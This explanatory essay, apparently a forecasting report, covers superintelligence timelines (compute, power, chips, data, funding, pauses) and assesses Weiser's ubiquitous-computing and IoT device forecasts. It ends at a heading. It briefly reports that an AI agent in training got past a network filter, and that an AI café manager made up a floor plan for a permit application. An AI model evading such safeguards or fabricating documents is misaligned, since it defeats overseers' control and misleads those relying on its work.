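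Defenders of a quick step can answer that a SAR would work on this problem. People learn new professions from far fewer examples than current AI needs, so better learning methods must be possible, and finding them is AI research. This is a good argument that data won't be a permanent barrier, but a much weaker one that the step would be quick, because researchers would still have to check that the new methods work in each field.

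METR's findings on speed don't settle the question, because AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says its estimate could be too high for this reason, among others, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low, because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even as it began to solve famous open problems. But mathematical proofs are also easy to check, so the example is weak evidence about work that isn't.

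Several researchers now expect all the steps to happen quickly. Greenblatt, who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, said METR's assessment made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

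Suppose two people each raise their probability of a SAR by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60% because of METR's assessment. One thinks that if a SAR arrives by then, there is an 80% chance that TED-AI will too, so her forecast for TED-AI rises from 16% to 48%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so his forecast rises from 2% to 6%. Their forecasts now differ by 42 percentage points, even if they agree about everything METR measured.

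## What computing power, electricity, data and new methods would superintelligence require?

A company that hands its research over to AI still needs chips, electricity and something for the AI to learn from. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure how much of these it would need. For decades, forecasters based their estimates on the human brain instead.

### Estimates from the brain

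Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina and got 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 (20 million billion) calculations per second. He expected an affordable computer to match that figure in 2019.

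*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, makes a more careful estimate of this kind. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

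Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much the brain can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 operations per second.

These figures cover only running a mind that has already learned what it knows. Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed for the learning in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Her lowest starting point was the computation a human brain does in about 30 years of life. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations. Her highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She weighted these and several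 estimates in between, and reached a median date of around 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years later she moved the median to around 2040.

Computers have since passed the lower estimates, and nothing dramatic happened when they did. An H100, the AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central figure and is ten times Moravec's. By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, but the model was far from able to do everything a person can.

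So brain-scale computing was not the threshold. Either current training methods need far more experience than a child does, or children are born with much that evolution has already worked out. The estimate based on evolution remains untested, and it is so large that no forecast for this century could depend on reaching it with today's kind of hardware. But AI has overtaken most people at mathematics and programming with far less computing, so those skills don't require that much.

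### How far can training grow?

Most forecasters now start from the computing that developers actually use and ask how long its growth can last. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest known run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Five more years at the same rate give

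5 × 10^26 × 5^5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 operations in 2030.

Fourfold growth would give 5 × 10^29, and sixfold growth 4 × 10^30.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. It assumes that a run could last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10 to 40% of the relevant supply.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
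|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The delays in the last row arise because some training steps can't start until others finish, however many chips are available.

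Their overall estimate was about 2 × 10^29, an eighth of the extrapolation above. They expected electricity to run short first and chips second. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, gives a lower figure of about 10^29, but this is a forecast of the trend, not a ceiling. The computing used for training would have to grow 2.9-fold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 10^29, and 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29. *AI in 2030* also puts the models of 2030 at 1,000 times the computing of the largest existing ones, or 5 × 10^29 if Grok 4 is the starting point. Any of these figures could easily be off by a factor of five.

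Even the lower figures would mean a large increase in computing. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

### Chips and memory

Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are now a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that if the American government pooled the country's resources, it could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, with chips as the bottleneck.

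AI chips are already in short supply. All three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, say they have sold most of their 2026 supply (The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a shortage of the wafers that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with its N3 process. Wiblin points out that the rent for an H100 chip used to fall every year but rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips had come out. The machines that print advanced chips are extremely hard to build, and the number in operation grows by only about 20% a year.

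The supply of computing power can still rise quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). But Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

Training runs have therefore been growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. This was possible because each run used only a small share of the world's installed AI computing, about 2.5% in 2025. If that share doubles every year, a single run would use 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030, leaving a fifth for all other companies, experiments and customers.

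Developers can't commit all their own chips to one run either. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity use is split about equally among training, experiments and answering users. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculates that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company's computing to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but would still require almost fivefold growth a year. Customers also need the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though the demand figure is highly uncertain.

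For a few years, the leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* relies on this. It projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, which is 2.25-fold growth in the world's supply multiplied by 1.5-fold growth in the company's share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their joint share grew 1.5-fold a year, it would reach between 68% and 100% by 2028, and after that only the growth in the world's supply would be left.

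Plans for individual sites already show some slowing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The list of planned sites runs from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million, at Meta's Hyperion, at the start of 2028. That is one doubling every ten months, although developers may yet announce larger sites. If Hyperion's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed on low-precision arithmetic, a two-month run would come to

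3.7 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^28 operations.

The fivefold trend calls for about twice that by early 2028. Meta would have to train for four months, or link two such sites.

### Electricity

The 2024 estimate for electricity started from a known case. To train its Llama 3.1 405B model, Meta used 16,000 H100s, each drawing up to 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are counted. That is 27 megawatts for a run of 4 × 10^25 operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is

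27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts.

The same method gives about 44 gigawatts for the extrapolated run of 1.6 × 10^30. That is at the top of the estimated range for a network of American sites and equals 9% of average US electricity generation in 2023.

One of the three savings, longer training runs, has not appeared. By 2025 the reported length of the leading runs had settled at around two months, slightly less than Llama's 72 days. If runs don't get longer, the two power requirements become about 17 and 130 gigawatts. Growth in the computing power used in training would also slow, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer runs.

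The largest sites now draw about one gigawatt. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and at that rate a site would pass 10 gigawatts around the start of 2029. That seems unlikely, since all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster in the United States, are together forecast to draw that much in 2030. Developers would have to spread training over several regions.

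However, electricity is easier to add than advanced chips. A developer can have new gas or solar plants running within three to five years of deciding to build them, and the equipment to power a training run should cost only about 40% as much as the chips. The difficulty is that developers must order plants by 2027 to have them running in 2030, before anyone knows whether the models of 2028 will justify them.

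### Money

The site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. If the trend to 10^29 operations continues, the leading cluster of 2030 would cost about $200 billion.

Companies are already spending on that scale, though across many sites. Investment in data centres and their equipment had doubled as a share of American GDP, to 1.4%, by early 2026. Five of the largest builders were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or raise the rest. Even so, an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors will eventually judge the spending by the revenue it produces. According to Wiblin, about $600 billion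 of investment in 2026 needs roughly $600 billion of revenue a year to earn a good return, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $200 billion a year by December.

The growth rates can't last long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, four times as much as a year earlier. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring its annual spending to about $2.6 trillion, or 8% of the present American economy. This is why Epoch AI thinks that scaling beyond the next few years would require an economic transformation. AI would have to be doing a large part of the world's paid work before anyone could afford to train the next model.

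### Data

Before 2027, developers may have used all the suitable public text that people have written. Epoch AI estimates the stock at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, and training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more, if models can learn anything useful about other subjects from them.

The more important replacement is data that AI generates itself. Developers train a model on its own successful attempts at problems. By one estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. So a shortage of data probably won't stop training runs from growing.

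The shortage could still determine what the models learn, because the method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. For other work, developers can use a second AI as the judge, but its ratings can only reflect what it has already learned. More chips don't remove the shortage, which is one reason some researchers think superintelligence needs a different method.

### Would more of the same be enough?

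Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known case against language models as a route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course only 37% of the time.

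In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions, mostly from video and experience, and uses those predictions to plan. He estimates that the eyes deliver about two megabytes of information per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model, and it includes knowledge of how objects behave that people rarely write down.

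The first argument is weaker now because it assumes that no error can be corrected, whereas current agents run their code, see that it fails and try again. The formula also shows why modest gains in reliability have a large effect. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, the success rate for 1,000 tokens rises from 37% to 90%. Wiblin similarly attributes the sudden usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 to more training, which made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed. LeCun's argument about experience is stronger, particularly for physical work, which is hard to learn from text.

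In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and said it would take about a decade to make them work. One problem he named was that they couldn't learn on the job. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it doesn't improve over months as a new employee does. It can use what it picks up during a task only while the relevant text or notes are in its input. Other critics said that AI would first have to become 100 times more reliable, or grow up as animals do.

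Two months later Karpathy compared the new coding agents to a magnitude-9 earthquake in his profession. Wiblin saw no progress during those months on any of the supposed obstacles, so the missing abilities were less necessary for programming than they had seemed. But Karpathy's second comment was about programming, and it doesn't show that he now thinks AI can do without those abilities elsewhere.

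In September 2025 Epoch AI said that AI had not visibly improved with scale at some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem unaided. Eight months later an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. It was a general language model and used no mathematical software. It ruled out possible approaches until one was left, borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and completed an argument so laborious that a mathematician who had started on it had given up. Wiblin considers this ambiguous evidence, because OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve, and because the model combined known tools without any sudden insight. Hundreds of results followed by October, which makes the missing failure count much less important.

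A set of video puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the job. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules of each game by playing it. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name had scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation's own like-for-like score was 62.7%. The higher score came from a set-up that used OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. Ordinary engineering therefore seems able to solve a large part of the memory problem, at least over one session. Nobody has shown that it can do the same for the knowledge a person builds up over a year in a job.

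The gap that has closed least is judgement in tasks where success is hard to score. By mid-2026, on GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month's work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, AI models start with $500 and run a simulated vending machine. They finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and $10,000 a year later, but the designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000.

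Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put one model in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and used up $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months. The planning mistakes are more informative than the losses, since most new cafés fail under human managers too. The shop's model also did hardly any long-term planning. In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

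How far more training would fix this depends on how well skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to other problems. If it carries over well, training on code and mathematics could make AI as good as humans, or better, at running a business or a research programme. Otherwise, the result will be AI that is superhuman at programming but has mediocre judgement. Wiblin knows of no published measurement of the effect. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to argue that any task with a checkable answer needs a new method. But superintelligence, as defined here, must also excel at tasks without checkable answers, and whether those need a new method remains an open question.

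The distinction between scaling up existing methods and inventing new ones is also less clear than the debate suggests. Reasoning models needed a new training technique in 2024, but researchers had expected something like it, and it worked only once the underlying models were large enough. Fast growth in computing power makes such discoveries more likely because researchers can test more ideas. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the scale of training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so the growth seen in the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If the missing abilities don't appear before the slowdown, superintelligence could be decades away.

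### A deliberate slowdown

All these limits concern what developers could do if they tried. Most forecasts with short timelines also assume that developers will keep trying, although they sometimes stopped in 2026.

Pauses in training that last only weeks hardly affect a forecast measured in years. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent in training got past a network filter, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

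A longer pause would need several companies or governments to act together. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, which calls for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they want the capacity for a coordinated pause. Wiblin, who decided against signing a well-known call for a pause in 2023, now thinks the benefits of slowing down are close to outweighing the costs. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not slow down.

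Forecasters mostly deal with this by stating the condition and leaving the adjustment to the reader. The adjustment is a weighted average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. A reader who sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and thinks it would cut the 50% to 10%, should expect one with a probability of

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

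Metaculus's questions have no such condition, so its forecasters should already have made this correction. This is one reason not to compare its dates directly with those of the AI Futures Project.

A pause in training can also delay progress by less than the length of the pause. If developers stop training for six months but keep installing chips at the recent rate, they resume with about 1.6 times as much computing power and can make up some of the lost time. An agreement that also limited new data centres would prevent this. The limit on data centres would be easier to check than the limit on training, because large sites are visible from space. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 of them, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

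## How much of the forecast of computers in everyday objects has come true?

Weiser's forecast of computers in everyday objects is the easiest of the three to check, because his 1991 article follows an imaginary office worker, Sal, through an ordinary day. Much of what she uses has a rough equivalent today.

| In Sal's day or Weiser's plans | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
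| A car mirror that shows traffic jams and helps find parking | Maps on phones and car screens | Yes |
| Screens shared with a colleague, and wall displays shared between offices | Video calls, shared documents and meeting-room screens | Yes |
| Windows that show neighbours' movements as abstract trails | Doorbell cameras | Yes, with less privacy |
| A lost instruction manual that beeps when she enters a code | Tracking tags for keys and luggage | Partly: owners buy and attach the tags themselves |
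| Machines that work together whoever made them | Groups of products that share one company's software | Partly |
| Computers that nobody notices | Thermostats and door sensors, but not phones | Partly |
| Pads that belong to nobody and lie around like scrap paper | Phones and tablets with owners and passcodes | No |
| Hundreds of connected computers in every room | A few connected devices, plus appliances with processors that connect to nothing | No |

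Some of Weiser's smaller guesses were wrong. He thought that privacy conventions and slow networks would prevent Sal's windows from showing video of her neighbours. He also expected most people to keep reading the news on paper.

### What arrived

The hardware did better than Weiser hoped. He expected a thin display of the late 1990s to have a processor with 16 megabytes of memory, and an ordinary phone now has about 500 times as much. Bell and Dourish (2006) pointed out in *Yesterday's tomorrows* that the processor and memory of a 1989 scientific workstation would by then have been poor even for a portable music player.

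Wireless networks have caught up with Weiser's forecast. He thought that a mobile device would need three connections: one for tiny distances, one for long distances and a fast wired one. He noted that nobody had invented a single kind of connection that could do all three jobs, and nobody has since. Instead, chips became so cheap that phone makers put several radios into every handset, a less elegant solution.

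The results for location are more mixed. In *Ubicomp Systems at 20*, a review of the field two decades after Weiser's article, Cáceres and Friday (2012) found that phones could easily locate themselves outdoors to within a few tens of metres, but that indoor systems were still expensive and difficult to calibrate. Weiser cared most about indoor location because he wanted computers to respond to the room they were in. Phones can now guide their owners to a tagged bag a few metres away, but most homes have no system for telling who is in which room.

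The phone is the biggest departure from Weiser's plan. He wrote that carrying a very powerful laptop is like owning just one very important book, because it still focuses attention on a single box. A smartphone is the same kind of machine, small enough to carry everywhere. Weiser's laboratory had little success in selling the alternative. Hong (2021) reports in *Technofutures in Stasis*, a study based on Weiser's surviving papers, that the wall display was the laboratory's only explicitly ubiquitous-computing device to reach the market before he died in 1999. The tabs and pads remained prototypes. In 1996 Weiser left to found a company selling a device that would keep information up to date across several machines, but the company closed within about a year.

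### What did not

Weiser correctly warned that software would be the harder part. According to Cáceres and Friday, it was still impossible in 2012 to write a portable application for ubiquitous computing. A programmer can write a phone app once and run it on millions of phones, but researchers who built a smart room usually had to write software for its particular sensors and screens, and that software was hard to move to another building.

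The main difficulty is still the one Weiser named, that devices come and go. The software has to find each new device, work out what it can do, connect it to the others and keep working when one disappears. A few projects managed this for devices they had planned for, but Cáceres and Friday judged that coping with devices the programmers had never seen was an unsolved problem. They also found no clear answer to who would pay for or manage such services.

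Companies have since solved the easier part of this problem. Matter, a standard released in 2022 with support from Apple, Amazon, Google and Samsung, lets a lamp from one maker respond to another's app. It covers basic functions such as switching and dimming, which are far simpler than picking up a blank tab and using it to move a document from a colleague's office to one's own wall, as Sal does. Each large company also has a commercial reason to make its own products work best with one another.

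The forecast failed most clearly in its promise of freedom from interruption. Weiser said that using a computer would become as refreshing as a walk in the woods. People don't notice some computers, such as those that control a car's brakes, but that was already true of such computers in 1991. The ones added to everyday objects since then mostly come with screens, accounts, alerts and updates. Bell and Dourish describe the devices of 2006 as "highly present, visible, and branded", and phones have since come to take up more of people's attention.

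Takayama (2017) argues that many readers take Weiser's 1991 article as a dream of putting computers everywhere and miss his deep concern with what living among them would be like. If she is right, the best-known numerical forecasts in this field are about the part of his vision that mattered less to him.

### Fifty billion devices by 2020

The most famous of those numbers comes from Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of Ericsson, a Swedish company that makes equipment for mobile networks. At a press conference in Barcelona in February 2010, he predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, including machines that communicate with other machines (Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010)). He repeated the figure as "our vision" in a March interview (Fortune's *Ericsson CEO devices not phones are the future of wireless* (2010)) and again to shareholders in April. Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders*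 (2010), the April press release, described the 50 billion as "connections", a looser unit because one device can have several.

A year later the same number appeared with a calculation attached. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, a white paper from the network-equipment company Cisco, put the number of connected devices at 12.5 billion in 2010 and predicted 25 billion by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. He described his method as taking 500 million devices in 2003 and applying a finding by Chinese researchers that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. That method gives very different results:

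500 million × 2^(7 ÷ 5.32) ≈ 1.25 billion in 2010

500 million × 2^(17 ÷ 5.32) ≈ 4.6 billion in 2020.

The published figure for 2010 is almost exactly ten times the calculated one. This may be a coincidence, since Evans attributes the 12.5 billion to the explosive growth of smartphones and tablets, or it may be the result of a misplaced decimal point. Either way, doubling 12.5 billion twice gives the 50 billion. A later estimate casts doubt on the 12.5 billion, because Cisco (2013) put the number of connected things at about 10 billion, fewer than it had reported for 2010.

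The best available count for 2020 is 21.7 billion active devices, from IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). Of these, 11.7 billion were IoT devices such as connected cars and industrial equipment, and the other 10 billion were mostly phones and computers. The forecast of 50 billion also included phones, so it should be compared with the total, and it was 2.3 times this count.

Evans's growth rate may have been about right. Working backwards from 21.7 billion at one doubling every 5.32 years gives 5.9 billion devices in 2010, less than half his figure. His starting figure was too high, which could explain the whole error in his forecast.

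Other forecasters made similar mistakes without that starting point:

| Forecast for 2020 | Made in | Billions | Phones and computers included? | Estimated actual, counted the same way | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 2010 | 50 | Yes | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| Evans, for Cisco | 2011 | 50 | Yes | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) | 2014 | 40.9 | Yes, but wireless only | 21.7 | 1.9 |
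| Gartner (2014) | 2014 | 25.0 | No | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Gartner, as reported by The Register (2015) | 2015 | 20.8 | No | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| Evans, revised | 2016 | 30 | Yes | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| IHS Markit | 2016 | 30.7 | Yes | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| International Data Corporation | 2016 | 28.1 | No | 11.7 | 2.4 |

The last three rows come from IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016), which also reports that Ericsson had cut its forecast to 28 billion by 2021. Even with only four years to go, these firms' forecasts were 40% to 140% too high. IBM's earlier forecast of a trillion connected devices by 2015 was much further off.

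Between its 2014 and 2015 forecasts, the market research firm Gartner cut its total for IoT devices in 2020 by 17% but barely changed its count for 2015, about 4.9 billion. This suggests that the error was in the expected growth. Even the lower forecast required growth of about 34% a year, while the number of IoT devices has recently grown by 12 to 14% a year.

The forecasters were also much better at predicting phones and computers than connected objects. ABI Research expected 32% of its 40.9 billion devices, or about 13 billion, to be phones, computers and similar "hub" devices. That was 1.3 times the actual number. Its forecast of about 28 billion other devices was 2.4 times the actual number. People already wanted phones in 2014, but nobody knew how many would pay extra for connected objects such as kettles.

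*Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* (Hunn) shows that Ericsson's forecast was least accurate for its own line of business. The company originally forecast 50 billion connected objects, including about 20 billion on mobile phone networks. At the end of 2025, five years after the deadline, there were 4.2 billion on those networks (Rogerson, 2026, *Cellular connected IoT devices to hit 6.5bn by 2030*). Each earns network operators an average of €0.31 a month.

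### What counts as a device?

No one can count connected devices directly, so research firms typically take each year's sales, subtract a share for discarded devices, and add the rest to the previous total. They also have to guess how many devices owners ever connect. An analyst at IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that people switch on about 90% of communications devices but may connect only 50% of internet-capable gadgets in cars. A firm that assumed 90% for both would then overstate the number of connected car gadgets by 80%.

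The count depends even more on the definition. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives IoT Analytics' forecast of 21.1 billion IoT devices at the end of 2025, up from 18.5 billion a year earlier, and IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) later confirmed the total. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026), a forecast for network operators, counts just over 4 billion IoT connections for the same year. Comparing the 21.1 billion with the 21.7 billion for 2020 also makes it look as if growth has stopped, because the 2020 figure includes phones and computers and the newer one doesn't.

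If there are still about 10 billion phones and computers, the 2025 total including them, as in the older count, is around 31 billion. IoT Analytics expects 39 billion IoT devices in 2030, and GSMA Intelligence forecasts 40.8 billion in *IoT market outlook to 2035*. Adding the same 10 billion brings both forecasts to about 50 billion, ten years after the original deadline. Both firms expect the total without phones and computers to pass 50 billion by 2035. The rule Mullins used to grade old forecasts allows a ten-year prediction to be off by at most three years.

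All these totals leave out the most common kinds of chip. Passive radio tags, which shops attach to clothes, have no battery and transmit a number only when a reader powers them. Microcontrollers, the small processors in microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes, mostly have no network connection. Manufacturers sell tens of billions of each every year, so including either would make the total several times larger. The totals also count a connected car as one device, although it contains dozens of processors.

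Which of these count depends on the prediction being tested. For Weiser's vision, the tags count because Sal uses one to find a manual, but the microwave oven doesn't count until it can communicate with other machines. Vestberg's prediction was about connections that a network operator could charge for.

A better test of "almost every object" would compare connected objects with all objects. Cisco estimated in 2013 that the world had 1.5 trillion things that could be connected, about 200 per person, and that 99.4% of them were not yet connected. On that estimate, the 31 billion connected devices of 2025 are about 2% of those things. That is fewer than four devices per person, while Weiser wanted hundreds per room.

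Many of the next few billion connected devices will be mundane, as Weiser might have wanted. Transforma Insights (2026) expects electronic shelf labels, the small screens that show prices in shops, to be among the most numerous connected devices by 2035. They are about the size of Weiser's tabs, and shoppers read them without thinking of them as computers.

### Did it arrive in another form?

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to success. Bell and Dourish, an anthropologist and a computer scientist, argued in 2006 that ubiquitous computing was already here and that researchers had failed to notice. They found that 47% of the papers at the field's main conference between 2001 and 2004 described a future that was about to arrive. Researchers who always look to the near future can never declare their work finished, and they can dismiss today's problems as details for somebody else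 to fix.

Their main example was Singapore. By the end of 2004, 92% of its people had mobile phones, and passengers hailed taxis by texting a code for their location. Since 1998, radio units in cars had paid tolls automatically, at prices that varied with the time of day. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government helped create online shrines so that families could honour their ancestors without visiting crowded cemeteries. Weiser had imagined mostly office work, but people also used the technology for religion, romance, protest and family arguments.

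Bell and Dourish also rejected the idea that the untidiness was temporary. They saw no reason to expect computer networks to become seamless, since subways, airlines and electricity grids are still uneven and need constant repair after decades of use.

They make a strong case that computing had become widely available, but their defence of Weiser's forecast is less convincing, because he had specifically said that he did not mean a portable machine in everyone's hands. The road tolls fit his description much better than the phones do, because the computers settle the payment as a driver passes under a gantry, and nobody has to touch anything.

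Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, thought that the field had the wrong goal. To stay out of people's way, a computer has to predict what they want before they ask. Rogers argued that daily life is too varied and subtle for this, and that such systems would probably succeed only in very restricted settings, like the automatic doors of a supermarket. IBM's BlueEyes project, which aimed to build computers that could sense a person's physical and emotional state, advertised a television that turned itself on when somebody looked at it. Such a television would annoy someone who had only glanced up from a book.

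Arithmetic supports her. Suppose a home has 100 devices that each act unprompted ten times a day and choose correctly 99% of the time. Together they would still make ten mistakes a day, and each mistake would interrupt someone. Adding devices therefore makes calm harder to achieve, so the two halves of Weiser's vision conflict.

Rogers also doubted that people should want such a life. She compared Sal to a Victorian aristocrat whose servants were expected to be invisible, and asked whether people would lose the ability to plan and remember for themselves. She preferred technology that helps people with active pursuits such as learning, creating or solving problems. Phones and laptops come closer to that aim than to Weiser's.

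Hong attributes the forecast's long life more to its usefulness than to its accuracy. Weiser's 1990 application for a military research grant ended with "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." His next application ended with the same words and a new date, 31 December 1997. The idea was vague enough to suit many purposes. After a workshop Weiser held in 1993, one colleague wrote that they still didn't know what ubiquitous computing was, and another suggested letting it be all things to all people. Commentators were calling smart devices a flop by about 2007 and the next big innovation by 2013. In 2017 the maker of a $400 connected juicer went out of business after journalists showed that customers could squeeze its juice packs by hand.

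Applicants for research money usually promise results by the end of the grant, so two grant applications don't prove that a forecast is empty. Hong's stronger point is that each revival shows new gadgets in an unchanged home or office and rarely mentions that companies profit from the data the gadgets collect. This criticism applies only partly to Weiser, who in 1991 named marketing firms among those who might misuse such data. He proposed building in encryption from the start. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but gives much less protection against the company that runs the service and holds the keys, as is usual with a smart speaker or doorbell.

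### Adding a language model

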